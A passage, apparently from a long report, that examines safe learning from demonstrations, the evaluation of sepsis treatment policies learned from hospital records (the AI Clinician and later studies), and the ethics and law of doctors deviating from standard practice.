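SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but the cost stayed far above the human demonstrators' zero in every task, and SafeQIL's reward was negative in two tasks. These figures come from three training runs per task, and the standard deviation of the cost in the button-pressing task (73) exceeded the average. An older method that infers explicit limits did better at driving in a circle, with a cost of 5.5 and a similar reward, but failed at the two tasks that involved handling objects.

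A likely reason for these modest results is that demonstrations don't show why people left something undone. A robot's driver may have avoided a route because it was dangerous or because another was shorter.

### What the methods take for granted

Many examples of an action make its measured results more reliable, but the action may still be unsafe. The heart drugs in CAST would easily have passed SPIBB's threshold, and a cardiologist advising an agent in 1988 might well have recommended them.

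*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) drops the assumption that the starting policy is safe. Its method sorts whole runs into good and bad, then trains the agent to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad. The paper proves that a policy will respect the harm limit if it reproduces the starting policy's runs except for all those that broke the limit. The method needs someone to identify the bad runs, but not to measure the harm. However, such a policy may not exist, because the same action can lead to both good and bad runs. The same CAST drug killed some patients and spared others, and doctors who prescribed it could not choose the outcome.

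Judging similarity is hard too. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm. They probably carry about the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by width alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Insulin dosing poses the same problem, since two patients with identical glucose readings need different doses if one had a large dose an hour ago. An agent whose records omit that dose will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask for help.

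The mentor also has to be almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no such mentor, it may be better to avoid the application. This condition is hard to meet because an agent asks most often about unusual cases, where clinicians may have little experience either. Their proofs also assume that the mentor answers immediately and follows a fixed policy, however many questions the agent asks. Hourly insulin doses leave time for an answer if someone is free, but the race car's controller acted 60 times a second, too fast for anyone to advise it.

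### How a bound widens

Under SPIBB, an action becomes available once the data contain enough examples of it. Treatment C needs 45 more patients to reach the threshold of 50, and because only 0.5% of patients receive it, that means treating about 9,000 more people in the same condition. The version that lets the agent use rare actions less often than the demonstrators did could cut C to zero and never collect those examples. Laroche and colleagues therefore suggest that this version may be the wrong choice for an agent that learns from successive batches of data. Under either version, a treatment that nobody has given stays at zero until someone outside the system tries it.

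Asking the mentor widens the bound faster, since each answer also covers similar situations, but it adds only what the mentor would have done anyway. SOOPER can go beyond both the records and the mentor. An insulin agent of this kind might move from 8 units to 9 and then to 10, using each result to narrow its uncertainty about the next step, and eventually reach 12 units, a dose no clinician gave. Wendl and colleagues' proof covers such steps only if the patient's response changes with dose no faster than a known rate. If glucose collapsed somewhere between 10 and 12 units, the agent could not predict it from good results at 10.

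## What happened when software learned treatment from clinicians' records?

Developers who can't let an agent experiment on patients have to train it on old records, and usually have to evaluate it on old records too. A common test case is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to keep blood flowing to the organs with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each a patient needs, so the records show different treatments for similar patients, and a program can compare the results.

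### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible treatments. From the records, the system estimated how each treatment moved patients from one state to another, then calculated which treatment in each state gave the best long-term result. Survival to 90 days scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. To keep the system from recommending treatments with almost no evidence, the researchers removed any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

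Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of return, and tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. The estimated average return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test records received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed its recommendations. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended doses.

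An average return of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who died in hospital in the test records. Halving deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, since more than a decade of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. The estimate could still be right, but a gain this large needs strong evidence.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

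The 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, as did GLUCOSE's estimated returns. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

w = Π [π_new(a) / π_clinicians(a)]

For each decision in a patient's record, researchers divide the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would have chosen it. The product of these ratios is the weight given to that patient's outcome, and the weighted average of all the patients' outcomes is the estimate for the new policy. Records count heavily when clinicians happened to act as the new policy would have, and count for little or nothing otherwise.

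Suppose the new policy always picks the same treatment for a given patient state, and clinicians chose that treatment half the time. Over ten decisions, only 1 in 1,024 records would match the policy throughout. A database of 10,000 patients would supply about ten useful records, and a single death among them would change the estimated mortality by ten percentage points. If clinicians had agreed with the policy 90% of the time, 35% of the records would match. The number of useful records therefore falls quickly as a policy deviates further from practice, especially when treatment involves many decisions.

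Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how many patients' records matched a learned treatment policy. The group included three of the AI Clinician researchers and trained a similar program on similar records. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had records that matched the policy and so counted in its evaluation. Those patients were also atypical, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

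Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by having their policy follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose something else the other 1%, which gave every record some weight. But in the ten-decision example, the few records that match completely would still have at least 90% of the weight on average, because 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90.

The records that match a policy may also come from unusually healthy patients. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', because the only patients whose records matched it were well enough to need neither treatment.

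Jeter and colleagues raised the same objection in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), after trying to reproduce the system. In most of their runs, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the AI Clinician's score could not come from untreated patients, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. The reply answers the charge that the program outscored doctors by recommending no treatment, but the method can still favour healthier patients in less obvious ways.

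In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the program's recommendation. They offered this as evidence that the program avoids treatments that doctors almost never give. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer of the decisions matched. Where agreement is 5%, only 1 record in 400 matches the program's recommendations over two decisions, so a treatment can have precedents and still be very hard to evaluate.

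### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Even with plenty of matching records, a comparison can mislead if doctors treated sicker patients differently. Suppose that a drug cuts deaths by a fifth in both mildly and severely ill patients, and that doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 4 of 50 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
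| Severely ill | 180 of 450 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All | 184 of 500 (37%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

Overall, the drug seems to more than double the death rate. Severity confounds this comparison because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include severity, researchers can compare equally sick patients. But if doctors judged severity partly from a patient's colour or breathing and never recorded those signs, no calculation on the records can fully correct the error.

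Gottesman and colleagues saw a related failure in their program, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The program had almost no examples of very sick patients left untreated, so it rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

They also cast doubt on the kind of evidence that Komorowski and colleagues drew from matching doses. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But they got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recorded doses were small and the sickest patients got the largest ones, so the patients whose doses were furthest from almost any recommendation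 were also the most likely to die.

Later researchers have tried harder to deal with confounding. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) limited their program to deciding when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on those of 10,217 patients from 227 US hospitals. The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group where 40% would otherwise die, 19% lower odds would mean that about 35% die.

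The researchers calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain this result. They also repeated the analysis with an outcome that treatment should not affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. These checks can expose some kinds of bias, but they cannot rule out that doctors who followed the rule also did other things well. The analysis also left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

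Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis give some reason for caution. They found no significant reduction in deaths, although they did not test this rule, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

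### Treatments that the records barely cover

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from the Boston hospital's records to compare treatment policies. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 (13%) of these occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the others, the simulator must use made-up outcomes.

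By default, it assumes that a rarely recorded treatment works like the average of the well-recorded ones for that state. Alif and colleagues compared this with the assumption that every such treatment kills the patient, and with the highest survival that any assumption would allow:

| Policy | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they work like the average | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|
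| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default assumption, choosing treatments at random looks almost exactly as good as following a doctor's judgment. The doctors' range is wide because they give at least one rarely recorded treatment in 48% of simulated stays. Rare choices are a normal part of practice, so an agent confined to well-recorded treatments has fewer options than the doctors it learned from.

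Alif and colleagues propose that researchers report a range for each policy and declare one better only if its worst case beats the other's best case. Of the comparisons involving rarely recorded treatments, 6.6% passed this test, and none of the 19 policies in one set passed it when compared with the doctors. The share rose to 46.3% on the assumption that the losing policy's rare treatments work no better than the average of the common ones. That assumption is cautious about safety, but it rules out the possibility that a rare treatment works better than the usual ones.

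The test depends on accurate data for the common treatments too. In simulators where Alif and colleagues knew the true answer, about one in ten approved comparisons was wrong when they estimated those data from a limited number of records.

A program that stays close to clinicians' habits can still choose treatments that rarely appear in their records. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 treatments. The model proposes several treatments for a patient, and a second program, trained on patient outcomes, selects the one with the best predicted result, much as in best-of-n sampling. On records set aside for testing, the estimated value of this method's choices was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' choices (95% confidence interval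 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues acknowledge that using a model that imitates doctors to propose treatments does not guarantee that the records contain enough examples of the one selected.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, studied steroids, which calm inflammation but can weaken the body's defence against infection. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions. The learned policy had a higher estimated return than doctors in two databases, with 1.94 against 1.84 in the first and 1.82 against 1.71 in the second. It also used steroids more sparingly. On the first day, it gave them to 55% of patients in the first database, compared with 63% for doctors, and to 22% in the second, compared with 47%.

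These returns came from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict a policy's future reward instead of reweighting past records. The method can learn from every record, but it has to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from what doctors did. The returns also seem too high. A patient's survival added 1 point and death subtracted 1, while improvements in organ function and blood glucose could add at most 0.15 points a day for seven days. Since 38.6% of patients in the first database died, the doctors' average return could hardly have exceeded 1.28, yet the paper reports 1.84. Until that discrepancy is explained, nobody can convert a gain of 0.10 into lives saved.

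### Choices made before training

A program's recommendations can also depend on how researchers divide time and group patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, trained a program, and repeated the process four times, each with a different random start for the sorting. The new programs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original program fell to 14%. Doctors would have no reason to prefer one version's advice over another's.

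Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps were too coarse to capture rapid changes in blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that the steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data. Most later studies kept the four-hour steps. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. The ranking changed with the training method, though one- and two-hour steps did best overall when the program used a fixed model of the doctors' behavior.

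Shorter steps make evaluation harder because the same stay contains more decisions. Forty hours of treatment contain 10 four-hour decisions or 40 one-hour decisions. If doctors agree with the policy on half of the four-hour decisions, 1 record in 1,024 matches the policy throughout. With one-hour decisions, doctors would have to agree 84% of the time for the same share of records to match.

### What agreement with clinicians proves

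High agreement with doctors means a program mostly recommends treatments with a known record. It can also mean that the program adds nothing, or that most of the decisions were easy. In the AI Clinician's test records, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time. A program that never recommended the drugs would have agreed with doctors 83% of the time about whether to give them, while withholding them from every patient who needed them.

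*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a good average can hide bad advice. The program it studied matched doctors on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions in the records of 6,928 patients. Its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But among patients whose reasonable treatment options varied most, its estimated value was 1.43 points lower than the doctors'. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the program's advantage was clearly smaller for these patients than for the others.

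The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians, after five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a treatment the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. If they had always followed the program's top recommendation, they would have done so 31.8% of the time. The unaided physicians chose that recommendation in only 8% of decisions, so the high agreement in the hospital records did not extend to these harder cases.

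Physicians who saw the recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. When the advice was poor, they often did well by choosing a dose close to the recommended one. Their improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance. The ratings also measured expert opinion, not survival, so a treatment better than anything the experts knew would have counted as a mistake.

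Agreement is especially weak evidence when it includes decisions that preceded a death. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) reports that a program's choices matched doctors' on 64% of all decisions and 86% of the last few decisions for each patient. Wanjari argues that the matches at the end show that the program has learned how to discharge survivors and respond to a crisis. But the final treatment of a patient who died may have been the best available, useless or harmful, and a match counts equally towards the agreement rate in each case.

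Low agreement with doctors also doesn't show whether the software chose better treatments, even when the estimated gain is large, because the estimates for rare treatments may be wrong. The gain is more convincing if most of it comes from treatments that doctors often gave to similar patients, which researchers can check by reporting the gain separately for common and rare treatments.

### What only a trial can show

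A randomized trial can do three things that off-policy evaluation cannot. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything that affects survival, including factors nobody recorded. A trial can also produce results for treatments missing from the records, and it shows what happens when doctors at a working hospital see the advice and can reject it.

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a treatment policy learned from sepsis records saves lives. The AI Clinician's developers have taken smaller steps towards one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a "shadow mode" test at two British hospital trusts, in which the doctors on duty would not see the recommendations. The next study, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, planned to run the system at the bedside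 in four intensive-care units with 64 participants, to find out whether this was practical before a large randomised trial. A copy of its registry entry retrieved in June 2026 lists the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

Trials have tested a simpler form of the AI Clinician's general advice to use less fluid and more vasopressor. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which emergency patients received either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid. Mortality was similar in the two groups, and the investigators stopped the trial early because they had become unlikely to find a difference. Another trial, in intensive care, found that restricting fluid did not reduce deaths. Both trials assigned one strategy to a whole group, so a program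 that picked the right patients for each strategy might still help. But the results don't support a gain as large as the one estimated for the AI Clinician.

Researchers continue to publish estimates based on records. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 19,711 recorded patient histories, without a trial, to estimate that their program would reduce sepsis mortality by 19.6% compared with the best rival program. Nguyen and colleagues judge that most evidence for individualised fluid treatment by AI is still retrospective and useful mainly for forming hypotheses. Trials of AI in sepsis care are possible, and Clinical Trials Arena reports one with 66 physicians and 301 patients. However, that trial tested whether feedback from a language model helped physicians follow an existing treatment protocol, not whether AI should deviate from one.

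The vasopressin rule is a good candidate for a trial because it concerns one drug that doctors already use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the model's developers plan to introduce it in clinical settings. If the rule lowered mortality from 40% to 35%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The investigators would also have to record which unusual recommendations doctors followed, because if doctors rejected most of them, the trial would mainly test the ordinary ones.

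## When may a clinician deviate without research review?

A trial of the vasopressin rule would need an ethics committee's approval before enrolling anyone. But a doctor who had read about the rule could start vasopressin early for the next patient in septic shock without asking a committee. The drug, dose and risk could be the same in both cases, and only the purpose would differ.

### The Belmont boundary

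The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the US Congress created in 1974, distinguished practice from research in *The Belmont Report* (1979). It described practice as having a reasonable chance of success, and research as testing a hypothesis to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", usually under a written protocol. A significant departure from accepted practice "does not, in and of itself, constitute research", even if the treatment is new and untested. But an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

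The size of the departure does affect when formal study becomes due. The commission wanted researchers to study "radically new procedures" at an early stage, and it expected hospitals' medical practice committees to insist on this.

| Doctor's purpose | Familiar treatment | Radically new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| To help this patient | No research review | No research review at first, but formal study at an early stage |
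| To learn something that holds for other patients | Research review | Research review |

Choosing between 2 and 4 units of insulin by coin toss to find out which works better is research, although clinicians give both doses every day. A physician who gives one patient 12 units is not doing research, but formal study may be needed if that dose becomes the physician's routine. The commission did not specify how new a procedure must be to count as radical, how many patients may receive it first, or what should happen if nobody studies it.

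Purpose is also hard to observe, and it can change. In *Creating a Distinct Medication-Use System for Children at the Point of Care*, Parrish and Cernak (2015) imagine a paediatrician who treats thrush, a fungal infection of the mouth, with fluconazole because the usual drug no longer seems to work. After some years she presents her cases to colleagues and then publishes them. Following the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, Parrish and Cernak ask how far the treatment differs from standard practice, how much it could harm the patient, and what the physician intends. They conclude that her work could count as research because she wanted to change standard practice and improve her chances of tenure. But the children she treated before she thought of publishing took the same drug at the same risk.

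The commission had heard doubts about relying on intent. Its *Appendix to The Belmont Report* includes a paper by Israel Goldiamond that proposes replacing intent as the test.

### Why the commission left practice alone

*The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the boundary between research and practice to Senate hearings on human experimentation in 1973. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that doctors had almost unlimited freedom to use techniques that nobody properly understood. He asked whether the country could tolerate letting the individual physician alone decide whether an experimental procedure was safe. Jay Katz, a witness, warned of a growing tendency to label studies as therapy so that they fell outside the existing guidelines.

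In July 1975 Robert Levine, a physician who advised the commission, wrote that it was impossible to describe research and practice as mutually exclusive sets of activities. By February 1976 the commissioners had decided that the two were distinct, and that they could occur together but "do not reside along a continuum". Levine later accepted this view.

The idea of generalizable knowledge made the sharper line between research and practice possible. Levine had first defined research largely by its aim of gaining new knowledge, but a doctor who orders a blood test also gains new knowledge. The new term excluded what a doctor learns about one patient. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, neither the commissioners nor later regulators ever analysed the term carefully, although US research regulations still depend on it.

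The number of poorly tested treatments in everyday use alarmed the commissioners, who did not believe that ordinary practice was safe. Stephen Toulmin, a staff member, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be inherently riskier than normal care. He and others thought some innovative treatments could be riskier than a well-designed study. Early drafts gave hospital boards and professional societies a duty to appraise poorly validated techniques already in use, but the commission cut that passage from the final boundaries section.

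The commission had no authority over medical practice, for political reasons. Commissioner Robert Cooke recalled that a mandate covering practice would have raised "such a fuss in Congress and in organized medicine" that the commission would never have existed. The Belmont Report therefore does not support the claim that doctors can safely deviate without oversight. The commission leaned towards more oversight of practice but did not propose regulations.

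### Unproven treatments under the Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, has maintained the *Declaration of Helsinki*, a code of research ethics, since 1964. The last paragraph of the 2024 version covers unproven treatments given outside research. Reiter (2024) compares its wording with that of the 2013 version.

Under the 2013 text, a physician "may use" an unproven treatment if no proven one existed or the known ones had failed. The physician had to seek expert advice, obtain consent, and judge that the treatment offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The 2024 text drops "may use" and the reference to the physician's judgement that the treatment offers hope. It describes a narrower situation, in which approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient cannot join a clinical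 trial. Physicians must still seek advice and obtain consent, and they must now explicitly weigh the risks, burdens and benefits. They must avoid compromising clinical trials and must never use such treatment to get around the protections for research participants.

The drafting group made these changes because of the COVID-19 pandemic. People had read "may use" as a right and relied on it to justify treatments that studies had already shown to be ineffective.

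Both versions state that researchers should later study the treatment's safety and efficacy. Neither requires a committee to approve the treatment beforehand or names anyone responsible for arranging the study. The paragraph doesn't define "unproven", so it's unclear whether an unusual dose of a familiar drug counts.

### Off-label prescribing

Doctors prescribe off-label when they use an approved drug for a condition, dose or kind of patient that the regulator has not approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts how companies market a drug, but doctors may prescribe it for unapproved uses on their own judgement. Under American paediatricians' official policy, off-label use is not research and needs no special consent or review, though Parrish and Cernak criticise the policy as too narrow. Many European Union countries require the patient's informed consent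 for off-label use.

Off-label prescribing is common, though its exact rate is unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) puts it at 12% to 38% of prescriptions from US doctors' offices. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined national data from 2001 on 160 common drugs. It classed 21% of uses as off-label and found little or no scientific support for 73% of those, or about 15% of all uses.

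Poorly supported uses also seem more dangerous. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 primary-care patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. The magazine The Rheumatologist reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, adverse reactions were 54% more frequent with poorly supported off-label use than with approved use (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%).

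With well-supported off-label use, the rate was 10% higher, with an interval from 12% lower to 38% higher. That group included only about 3,400 prescriptions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Doctors may also have chosen untested uses for patients who were more fragile in ways the records did not show. Still, the results suggest that the strength of the evidence predicts risk better than regulatory approval does.

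Off-label prescribing is not always a deviation from normal practice. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found off-label rates ranging from 3.3% outside hospitals in Italy to 94% among newborns on an Irish intensive care ward, where a doctor who refused to prescribe off-label would be deviating from normal practice.

An off-label use can become standard without anyone settling whether it works, as happened with the antidepressant trazodone. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label. Most were for insomnia, and trazodone was the most frequently prescribed drug for it. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use trazodone for insomnia, but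 two systematic reviews concluded that it works.

A large trial could resolve the disagreement. Kadiyala and colleagues put spending on trazodone for insomnia at nearly $195 million in 2019, about ten times the $19 million that a trial for FDA approval typically costs. But the manufacturers have little reason to pay for one, because a bad result would cut their sales and a good result could attract competitors now that the drug is off patent. Epocrates' *Got an off-label win?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the FDA asked clinicians and researchers to nominate off-label uses that published evidence already supports but that no company has enough financial incentive to seek approval for. That may help well-studied uses, but it does not produce trials of uses that lack evidence.

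China's 2021 Physician Law permits off-label prescribing only when no better treatment is available, medical evidence supports the use and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that poorly supported off-label use among inpatients in one hospital's obstetrics department fell from 30% in the first half of 2021 to 9% a year later. The comparison had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the drop.

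American doctors' freedom to prescribe off-label is also disputed. In an *Amicus Brief* (2026) filed in July, medical societies argue that the federal government's legal theory would criminalise evidence-based care. They point out that the government itself pays for off-label drugs.

### What courts accept

If a treatment harms a patient who then sues, a court has to decide whether the doctor was negligent. The law in England and the United States does not require doctors to do what most of their colleagues do.

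The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about relaxants, which carried their own risks. Bolam lost his case after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if others disagree.

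In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject competent experts' opinions only rarely, and the family that brought the case lost.

Many American states have a similar doctrine, called the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" rule, but they differ on how much support a doctor needs. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's highest court required the backing of a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals. In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court refused to count supporters and instead asked what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do in the same circumstances.

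These rules protect rare treatments better than novel ones. A doctor who gave the rare 8-unit dose of insulin could probably find respected specialists to defend it, but the first doctor to give 12 units might find no established body of opinion to support that dose.

The English High Court faced this difficulty in *Simms v Simms* (2002). The families of two teenagers with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, asked for a drug that doctors had never tried on people with the condition. The judge allowed it because the patients had no alternative and some chance of benefit. She observed that doctors would never have tried penicillin or heart transplants if they had waited for full compliance with the Bolam test.

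Malpractice law is a weak check on bad practice because courts judge treatment largely by professional opinion. A cardiologist who prescribed the CAST drugs in 1988 was following accepted practice and would probably have won if sued.

### The case for clinical innovation

Those who defend doctors' freedom to innovate point to the treatments it has produced. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* (Ghaemi and Goodwin, 2007) argues that every new class of psychiatric drug began with an innovation or a chance observation in the clinic. Doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, lifted patients' moods. A clinician trying a possible schizophrenia drug saw that it relieved depression instead, which led to tricyclic antidepressants.

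Ghaemi and Goodwin's main example is lithium. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade found that it calmed guinea pigs, took it himself, and then gave it to patients with mania. The first patient improved markedly but later developed lithium poisoning and died after a year. Cade reported his findings in detail and stopped using the drug. Other researchers then showed in randomised trials that it was safe and effective at lower levels. Ghaemi and Goodwin doubt that Cade could have given lithium to people today, because he would not have had enough animal data to justify it.

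They propose four conditions for ethical innovation. The doctor should have a plausible hypothesis, intend to report the results, be willing to report unexpected effects, and obtain consent to an unusually high standard. They contrast Dr. X, who tries new drugs on most of his patients and never publishes, with Dr. Y, who publishes after five or ten patients and sometimes helps set up a proper study. They prefer Dr. Y but don't think Dr. X is necessarily unethical.

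Under the Belmont boundary, Dr. Y is more likely to need research review because she sets out to learn something that will help other patients. Dr. X can expose more people to the same drugs and avoid review by learning nothing systematic from them. This is Ghaemi and Goodwin's best argument, but it counts against a test based on purpose more than it supports leaving innovation unreviewed.

Their history is less persuasive. It lists successes but omits the treatments that doctors tried and abandoned, and Ghaemi and Goodwin acknowledge that they found no empirical studies of clinical innovation in their field. Even with lithium, trials established the safe level. Off-label prescribing also has its weakest support in psychiatry. In a summary of Radley and colleagues' study, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports strong evidence for only 4% of off-label uses of psychiatric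 drugs. Both Ghaemi and Goodwin disclosed research funding from a drug company and places on several companies' speakers' bureaus, and drug companies profit when doctors find new uses for their products.

### The learning health care critique

In two 2013 papers in the *Hastings Center Report*, Faden, Kass and colleagues argued more broadly that the distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to who needs protection. Beauchamp, who had worked on the commission's staff, was a co-author. A hospital that wanted to randomise patients between morning and evening doses of a common blood-pressure pill would need research review and, usually, each patient's consent. But a doctor can prescribe trazodone to a thousand people with insomnia without any review. The rules thus overprotect people in low-risk studies and underprotect patients who receive untested care.

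They propose a "learning health care system", in which hospitals continuously study the results of ordinary care. Clinicians and institutions would have a duty to contribute to this learning, and patients would have a more limited duty to take part. The amount of oversight would depend on how an activity affects patients' care, risks and choices, whether or not anyone calls it research.

One reply is that research changes how a patient's treatment is chosen, even when every option is ordinary care. The SUPPORT trial randomly assigned 1,316 extremely premature American infants to a lower or higher range of blood oxygen, both within the limits doctors already used. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group. Severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the higher. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research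 Protections criticised the consent forms for failing to explain such risks to parents.

The trial's supporters answered that doctors had already been choosing between these oxygen levels without knowing which was safer. On that view, the infants faced a similar risk outside the trial, and only the trial could reveal it. This is a good reason to run such studies, but researchers still need to tell parents that chance will decide part of their child's care. Two common treatments can still differ in how often patients die, and researchers often can't tell whether a comparison is low-risk until they have the results.

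Another reply is that, in practice, a review board can usually recognise a protocol and a hypothesis, whereas a risk-based system needs someone to estimate the risk first. If the doctor who wants to avoid review makes that estimate, the loophole that worried Katz in 1973 opens again.

Neither reply defends the lack of oversight for untested care. A health system could add checks on poorly supported treatments and leave research review unchanged. The Quebec figures give some support for adding these checks. The case for relaxing research review, though, depends more on the particular study.

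In a 1970s paper in the *Appendix*, Donald Campbell and Joe Cecil suggested a compromise to the commission for studies that really are low-risk. They were writing about social research, such as surveys and evaluations of government programmes, and feared a "monstrous bureaucratic burden" if boards had to approve every project in advance. Under their plan, an investigator would file the full proposal with a sworn statement that it did not endanger participants' rights, and could then usually start at once. The board could inspect or stop the project at any time, and it might fully review a random tenth of such projects. A hospital could ask the same of doctors who plan to give an untested treatment to a series of patients, but only where a late inspection would still leave time to prevent serious harm.

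## How well has medicine overseen its own deviations?

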